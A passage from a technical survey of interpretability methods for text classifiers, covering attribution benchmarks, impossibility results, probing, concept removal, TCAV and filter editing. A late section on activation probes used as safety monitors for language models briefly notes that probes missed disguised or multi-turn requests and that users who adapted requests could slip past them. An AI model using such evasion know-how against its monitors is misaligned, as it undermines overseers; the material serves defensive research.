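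| Decision trees | −0.05 / −0.13 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.10 / −0.11 |

LIME was clearly the best for guessing predictions, so its 5,000 copies may have been worth running. But Grad-CAM-Text came close on reviews, where the difference was not statistically significant. It multiplies each pooled value by its gradient if the gradient is positive, then assigns the result to the winning n-gram, which takes little more computation than one forward pass. Good results in this task don't guarantee faithfulness, because a method could do well by selecting words that people associate with the predicted class, whether or not the network relied on them.

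None of the methods helped much with the other two tasks. On reviews, people couldn't reliably tell which network was worse, even though one had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 0.81 and the other 0.90. When two explanations were of similar quality, they tended to prefer the one with more highlighted text. When an uncertain prediction was wrong, the average score was negative for every method, so people accepted the error more often than they corrected it.

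### What no attribution can tell us

Even a correctly computed attribution may not answer the question someone has. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for questions about small changes to one feature, such as whether raising it would raise the output. Their theorem has five premises:

1. The attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output at the baseline.
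2. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone.
3. The baseline includes values outside the small range we are asking about.
4. The network could be any of a rich class of functions, which can behave in any chosen way near the input and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere.
5. We see only the attributions, and want a rule for reading them that works for every network in the class.

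It follows that no rule can do better than guessing. Suppose a feature has the value 3 and its baseline is 0, and two networks give these outputs:

| Feature value | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Network B | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

With only one feature, the first premise fixes the attribution at 2 − 0 = 2 for both networks. But increasing the feature raises network A's output and lowers network B's. The second premise extends the argument to networks with many features, because it assigns zero to features that have no effect.

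Integrated gradients and SHAP meet the first two premises, and ordinary neural networks are rich enough for the fourth. The fifth is easier to dispute, because training might produce only networks for which attributions are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but not on text. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images.

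Attribution still has several uses. A trace correctly describes how the classifier reached the margin, and the theorem only limits what we can infer from it about other inputs. In a linear model, attributions do predict the effect of changes. A gradient predicts whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. The theorem also assumes that features take a range of values, so it doesn't directly cover deletion, where a word is either present or absent. Attributions can still mislead about deletion, as the trace score of "superb" does.

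We can also change the input and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for a network whose output can't change faster than its input, n random tests have a 1 − (1 − 2ε/δ)^n chance of detecting an effect of size ε within a distance δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five tests of a single feature give a 92% chance. If ten features may change together, it takes about 20,000 tests to exceed 90%. More computation does provide a guarantee here, but the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Testing the deletion of one particular word takes only a single run.

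*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit. Scores for single features can't represent even very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but scores for groups can. In the six-word review, "superb" and "wonderful" would similarly need a joint score to show the effect of deleting both.

### The rankings on newer language models

The earlier rankings have not held up on language models. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in a common test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution. The test keeps more words for methods with higher average attributions, which makes those methods look better. On film reviews, it kept an average of 80 words with random attributions and 18 with integrated gradients, and the random attributions did better on sufficiency, 0.132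 against 0.089.

Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of words, then tested two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. No method was clearly best for sufficiency. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with 16 steps both averaged 0.504 on one model, and they averaged 0.467 and 0.458 on the other. Blanking out one token at a time, which needs many passes, got 0.495 and 0.463, while random scores got 0.427 and 0.365. The methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half the words, so they were poor at identifying a small sufficient set. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the top words were in the wrong order or the models needed more context.

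When a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a word in the prompt can influence the answer through that reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces this indirect influence as well as the word's direct influence. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 8 billion parameters, tracing both improved all 40 results in masking tests on two datasets, by 11% on average. With each of the five attribution methods used, the gain came from covering more of the computation.

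The direction of an effect can be harder to predict than its size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions for 116 internal features of a language model with what happened when researchers changed those features. In the linear case, SHAP and integrated gradients correlated at 0.26 with the features' importance but at about zero with the direction of their effects. A linear probe's weights correlated at 0.41 with the direction. The near-zero correlation for the attributions fits Bilodeau and colleagues' warning that a positive attribution doesn't mean that increasing a feature will increase the output.

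### What each answer costs

The table below gives the number of passes for a 50-word text and, in brackets, the approximate computation for a one-layer text CNN with cached slot scores, not counting the initial pass. The last column repeats the hit rates for hybrid newsgroup posts from 2018, where choosing a random word scored 21%.

| Method | Question it answers | Passes | Guarantee | Measured faithfulness |
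|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Which n-grams did the network use, and what did each word add? | 1 forward | Exact with one layer of filters and a weighted sum | 89%, from its equality with gradient times input |
| Gradient, length | Where would a tiny change matter most? | 1 forward, 1 backward | Exact for tiny changes, except at ties | 79% |
| Gradient times input | What did each word add? | 1 forward, 1 backward | Equals the trace in a one-layer text CNN | 89% |
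| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | How does the change from a baseline divide among the words? | 50 forward, 50 backward | Adds up to the change, apart from a small numerical error | 89% |
| Occlusion | What happens without this one word? | 51 forward (under 0.2) | Exact for each single deletion | 82% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | Which words matter on average across altered copies? | 5,000 forward (17) | None | 89% for the substring version with 3,000 samples |
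| Kernel SHAP | How does the margin divide, averaged over all orders? | 2,148 forward (7) | Approaches the Shapley values with more samples | Not tested |
| Exact Shapley values, filters of width one | The same | 1 forward, plus about 2% for sorting | Exact if a weighted sum follows the pooling | Not tested |
| Backward selection | Which few words are enough? | Up to 1,275 forward (4) | Sufficient under deletion, but perhaps not the smallest set | Not tested |
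| Testing every subset | What is the smallest set that is enough under deletion? | Up to 1.1 × 10^15 forward (4 trillion) | Smallest sufficient set | Exact by definition |

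## Probing: reading information from hidden layers

The methods described so far explain a decision through the words of the text. Probing tests whether a network's hidden values contain information about a chosen property of the text, such as whether a review mentions music. Probing usually takes little computation, but an accurate probe doesn't show that the property affected the decision.

### Building a probe

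We can build a probe for a text CNN in five steps:

1. Choose a property.
2. Label a set of texts according to whether they have it.
3. Run the network on each text and store the pooled vector.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels from the stored vectors, without changing the network.
5. Test the classifier on labelled texts that it wasn't trained on.

The trained probe has one weight for each pooled value. It multiplies each pooled value by its weight, sums the products, adds a constant, and predicts that the text has the property if the result is above zero.

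With Kim's 2014 network, storing the pooled vectors of 1,000 texts takes 1,000 forward passes. Training the probe by going through the stored vectors 1,000 times takes about as much computation as 36 more forward passes. After that, the probe needs only 300 multiply-adds for each new text, on top of the 16.86 million the network already uses to classify it.

Labeling the texts is often the slowest part of probing. A person who takes ten seconds per text needs almost three hours to label 1,000 texts, while the computation takes seconds or minutes. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) avoids most of this work by taking sentences from the Wikipedia article about a concept as positive examples and sentences from random articles as negative ones, usually 200 of each. Some of these labels are wrong, because a sentence from an article about music may not mention music.

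### Present in the network but unused

In the six-word review, filter C responds to "music" but has an output weight of zero. A probe with weights (0, 0, 1) and a constant of −1 scores the pooled vector (3, 2, 2) at 1, so it correctly predicts that the review mentions music. If we delete "music", the probe's score falls to −1 and its prediction changes, but the classifier's margin stays at 1.

Max pooling limits what a probe can recover because it gives many different texts the same pooled vector. No probe on this network could tell whether the praise came before the complaint or whether "superb" appeared once or three times. Wider filters preserve some word order within an n-gram, but not the order of distant n-grams. A probe might still roughly estimate a text's length, because a longer text gives each filter more chances of a high score.

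We could also train a probe on the n-gram scores before pooling. Kim's network computes 14,100 of these for a 50-word text, and a probe trained on them could recover much more about word order. But pooling passes only each filter's highest score to the output layer, so much of what the probe found could not have affected the decision.

### Checking what the probe has memorised

A probe with many weights can learn a task largely by itself. If the hidden values identify each word, for example, the probe can memorise which words are usually nouns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this effect on ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector depending on its context. The probes assigned one of 45 parts of speech to every word.

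"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" uses a control task in which each word in the vocabulary is given a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The probed model, ELMo, could not have learned these tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorising them. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

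| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real task but by 21.6 on the control task. The high accuracy of the probe with this layer is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's accuracy. Selectivity can also change a comparison between ELMo's layers. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

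*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the best possible probe for that task simply memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found another problem with control tasks, using a probe that works through prompts. The probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech, although other tests suggested that it learned unusually little by itself. One explanation is that hidden values can help even with random tags, because they identify the words.

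Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to what they are probing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning will help when copied into a run without such reasoning. States from earlier in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The paper therefore also trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. All 50 probes at the main layers beat their controls, by an average of about 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

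### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is to learn a property from the hidden values. They imagine two people who both have the hidden values, but only one has the labels, and count the bits that person needs to send the labels to the other. If the labels are easy to predict from the hidden values, few bits are enough.

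In their online code, the sender transmits the labels in portions. Both people train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to shorten the next portion. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(y_{i+1})

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first portion, K is the number of possible labels, and p_i(y_{i+1}) is the probability that the probe trained on the first i portions gives to the correct labels in the next one.

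Suppose we want to send 1,000 labels, each marking whether a review mentions music. The first 100 take one bit each. If a probe trained on them gives the correct label a probability of 90% every time after that, each of the other 900 takes 0.152 bits, and the total is 237 bits. With random labels, the probe would be no better than a coin toss, and the total would be about 1,000 bits.

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with parts of speech in 2020, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives the real task first and the control task second.

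| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Online code, thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate with random tags than with real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. Across ten combinations of probe size and depth, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Code length also distinguished ELMo from a version with random weights above the word vectors. A probe on the first layer of the random version still reached 95.7% accuracy, against 97.8% for the trained one, but its code length was 294,000 bits instead of 192,000.

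Voita and Titov trained the probe on growing shares of the data, from 0.1% to 50%. These shares add up to about the size of the whole dataset. If we have stored the hidden values, the runs need no further forward passes and together take only roughly as much computation as training one more probe.

### Properties that cannot help with the task

Even a very short code doesn't show that the network uses a property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide how two sentences are logically related. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks choose between classes. They built similar versions for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object, and compared each with ordinary training data of the same size.

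One of their networks was an LSTM that kept the highest value of each hidden unit over the sentence, much like max pooling in a text CNN. Probes on this network had the following accuracies, where guessing would give 50%:

| Property | Ordinary training data | Same value in every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Number of the subject | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| Number of the object | 74.8% | 72.4% |

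Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained this LSTM on the full data with random initial word vectors, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 78.3% to 62.9%. Kim's text CNNs also started from pretrained vectors, so a probe on one of them could easily detect properties that came from those vectors and are irrelevant to the classifier's task.

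Pretraining wasn't the only source. In an artificial task, the network had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the letter "c" appeared at random elsewhere. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance, although accuracy was lower in smaller networks.

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one. This is especially true of a text CNN whose only step after pooling is a weighted sum. The margin is then a linear function of the pooled vector, so if no linear probe can predict a property from that vector, the margin can't predict it either. A single failed probe is weaker evidence, because it may have been trained on too few labeled examples.

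### Removing a property

To test whether a network uses a property, we can remove it from the hidden values and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe with weights v and removes the part of each hidden vector p that lies in the direction of v:

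p′ = p − [(v · p) / (v · v)] v

It then trains another probe on what remains, and repeats this until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. In the six-word review, removing the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (3, 2, 0). The margin is still 1, so the test correctly shows that the mention of music didn't affect the decision.

Removing any information could harm a network, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They measured how often BERT identified the word at each position when the words were visible in the input. The original model identified the word 94% of the time.

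| Property | Probe accuracy | BERT after removal | BERT after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic parts of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes found the starts and ends of phrases far more accurately than guessing, but removing this information didn't hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only 0.085. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because INLP removed as many as 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers, and removing that many random directions did nearly as much damage.

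In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) raise the deeper objection that a probe may rely on information that merely accompanies the property, in which case the removal destroys that information too. Suppose every labelled review that mentions music has the pooled vector (3, 2, 2), and every other review has (0, 2, 0). Filter C alone separates the two groups, but they also differ on filter A, so a probe trained to leave the widest possible gap between them will use weights in the direction (3, 0, 2).

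Removing this direction from the six-word review leaves (0, 2, 0), and the margin falls from 1 to −2. This flips the decision, so the test wrongly suggests that the mention of music mattered. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can make this mistake even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy. The property and the task only need to be correlated among the examples closest to the probe's boundary. In their experiments on four datasets, INLP removed more of the information the task needed as this correlation grew stronger across the data, until the classifier did no better than chance.

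*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the BERT experiment with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for all others. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could use. The table shows BERT's accuracy after each removal, with its accuracy after removing random directions in brackets.

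| Method | Grammatical relations | Detailed parts of speech | Basic parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so those results don't show that BERT used those two properties. With the newer methods, targeted removal did more harm than random removal in every case. For grammatical relations, mean projection removed 41 directions, while INLP removed up to 779.

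The estimated importance of a property still depends heavily on the removal method. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Kumar and colleagues' objection still applies to more precise removal. In the music example, the difference between the two averages is also (3, 0, 2), so mean projection would flip the decision too.

### Joining a probe to a gradient

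Instead of removing a property, we can ask how the output would change if we added a little more of it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors for this purpose. (This is Been Kim, not the designer of the 2014 text CNN.) A concept activation vector v is the direction of a linear probe's weights, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the output h to the concept is the gradient of h with respect to the hidden values, multiplied by v:

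S = ∇h · v

A positive S means that moving the hidden values slightly towards the concept raises the output. For the margin of the six-word review, the gradient is (1, −1, 0). The clean music probe has v = (0, 0, 1), so S is 0. The probe that also relied on praise has v = (0.83, 0, 0.55), so S is 0.83. The gradient correctly shows what the network does with the direction, but not whether the direction stands for music.

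Kim and colleagues describe a whole class with the TCAV score, the share of the class's examples for which S is positive. In a text CNN with only a weighted sum after the pooling, the margin has the same gradient for every text, so the score can only be 0 or 1. One dot product gives the same information and also the size of the effect. The score is more useful when a hidden layer follows the pooling, because S can then differ between texts.

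Even a random set of examples produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues typically train the probe 500 times against different random examples. They accept a concept only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5. In the music example, small errors in the probe's weights could make S slightly positive in half the runs and slightly negative in the rest. The scores would then average about 0.5, and the test would correctly reject the concept. The 500 runs take little computation, because we can store the hidden values, and some of Kim and colleagues' image concepts needed only 30 examples.

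The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes an application to text that measured how sensitive abusive-language classifiers are to implicit abuse. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that the vectors for different concepts can be entangled and that a concept's vectors in different layers can have inconsistent effects. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that using more examples reduced random variation in the vectors for BERT on IMDB reviews, but that TCAV scores can remain unstable when S is close to zero.

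### Letting people switch off filters

A text CNN's filters respond to recognisable phrases, so people can judge them without training a probe. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) showed people a word cloud for each filter, made up of the n-grams that max pooling had selected from the training texts. People chose which class, if any, each cloud fitted. If their answer didn't match the filter's output weights, the researchers switched the filter off by setting those weights to zero. They then retrained the rest of the output layer.

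Their networks had only 30 filters each, and ten crowdworkers judged each filter, so each network required 300 answers. In the first experiment, they trained networks on 500 Yelp reviews and used the answers to rank the filters. Switching off the ten best filters hurt performance substantially, while switching off the ten worst slightly improved it. For product categories, however, switching off even the ten worst slightly hurt performance.

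In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to tell biographies of surgeons from those of nurses. The networks often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. Based on the crowdworkers' answers, the researchers switched off an average of 11 filters, which reduced the gender gap in false positives from 0.250 to 0.163 and the gap in false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149. One annotator then switched off every filter with prominent gendered phrases, such as "she supervises nursing students". This narrowed the gaps further and lowered the F1 score only from 0.950 to 0.933.

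The method worked less well for detecting abusive language, where following the crowdworkers' answers increased gender bias. Many filters responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the crowdworkers considered these filters relevant to abuse. Switching off all filters that responded to gendered phrases, 18 out of 30 on average, reduced most of the measured bias but also lowered F1 by 4% on one dataset and 1% on another.

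Switching off filters helped most when the test texts came from a different source than the training texts. Networks trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from those about atheism had learned to associate names such as "Keith" and "Schneider" with atheism. After the researchers switched off an average of 14 filters, F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects. This is stronger evidence of what the classifier uses than a probe's accuracy, because the researchers changed the classifier and measured the result.

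The human work grows with the number of filters, so Kim's 300 filters would require 3,000 answers at the same rate. A filter can also respond to several kinds of phrase, as one did to both "go wrong when" and "was super intriguing". Switching off such a filter removes its useful responses along with its harmful ones.

### Probes as classifiers

Probes can also classify text themselves, without explaining anything. They can reuse the hidden values that a large language model computes for every text it processes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses probes this way with Llama 3.3 70B, and notes that the hidden values need no extra computation if the model is already answering the user.

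Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as using Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro as a separate classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also tested cascades, in which the probe decides clear cases and passes the rest to a language model. Passing on 8% of requests gave a lower error rate than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty was large. Another cascade had a lower test loss than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

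Probes also do well on ordinary text classification. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) trained probes that combine hidden values from several layers and tokens of a language model. They were competitive with other methods on IMDB, SST-2 and an emotion dataset. Having the language model also do the classification reduced delay and memory use compared with running a separate classifier first.

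These savings depend on the language model already being run for another purpose. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion multiply-adds per token, or 400 billion for a text of 50 tokens. That is more than 20,000 times as many as Kim's text CNN needs for 50 words, so running such a model only to supply a probe would usually be wasteful. Some methods also run the model several times per text. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) classifies texts from the hidden values of an unchanged encoder but puts each text into 17 different prompts, which takes 17 passes through the encoder. The method also needs as many labelled texts as ordinary fine-tuning.

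### New kinds of text

Probes often become less accurate on texts unlike those they were trained on. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a short passage in a long text. If ten tokens score 5 and the others score −1, the average is 0.2 in a text of 50 tokens but −0.99 in one of 5,000.

One of their solutions, MultiMax, keeps the highest score instead:

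f = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

Here y_j holds the transformed hidden values of token j, and v_h is one of several learned weight vectors. This is the same computation as a text CNN with filters of width one and output weights of 1. We can therefore trace the score back to the highest-scoring token for each v_h, although that token's hidden values also depend on the words before it. Another of their designs takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens.

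These designs worked better on long prompts without needing long training texts, which would have raised the cost of training more than tenfold. They didn't fully solve the problem for multi-turn conversations or disguised requests, and people who adapted their requests to the probe could still get past it.

Small changes in wording can also make a probe fail. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained to separate true statements from false ones can fail when the statements contain negations. These probes may have learned features that merely accompany truth in the training data, as the music probe in the earlier example learned to respond to praise. The study therefore prioritizes accuracy on new kinds of text over accuracy on text like the training data.

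### Simple probes and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's hidden values as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features respond to a recognisable concept, so a probe that uses them might be easier to understand and need fewer labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 classification datasets, mainly with the language model Gemma 2 9B.

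Probes on the hidden values of the last token usually outperformed those based on sparse autoencoders, which did better on only 2.2% of the datasets. The autoencoder probes didn't help on average when labels were scarce or wrong, or when one class was much rarer than the other. In a second comparison, on 60 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues took each autoencoder feature's highest value anywhere in the text (max pooling). The autoencoder probes then did better 19.6% of the time, but the simple probes still used only the last token. When the simple probes could also use the whole text, that share fell to 8.7%.

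Other studies have reported better results for sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, explains that such studies differ in how they combine tokens, which features and classifiers they use, and what they compare against. Their results therefore needn't contradict each other, but an apparent advantage can shrink when the simple probe is as well designed as the sparse autoencoder method.

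Kantamneni and colleagues used readable features to find a flaw in a dataset for separating human text from ChatGPT's. One feature reached an AUC of 0.82 on this task although it mainly responded to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. The researchers also found this flaw with an ordinary probe, by looking at the tokens it scored highest.

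The autoencoder probes also tended to do worse than simple ones on new kinds of text. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Kantamneni and colleagues then had a language model pick out irrelevant features to remove, much as people had done with the text CNN's filters in 2020. Removing these raised the AUC on the French texts by only 0.024.
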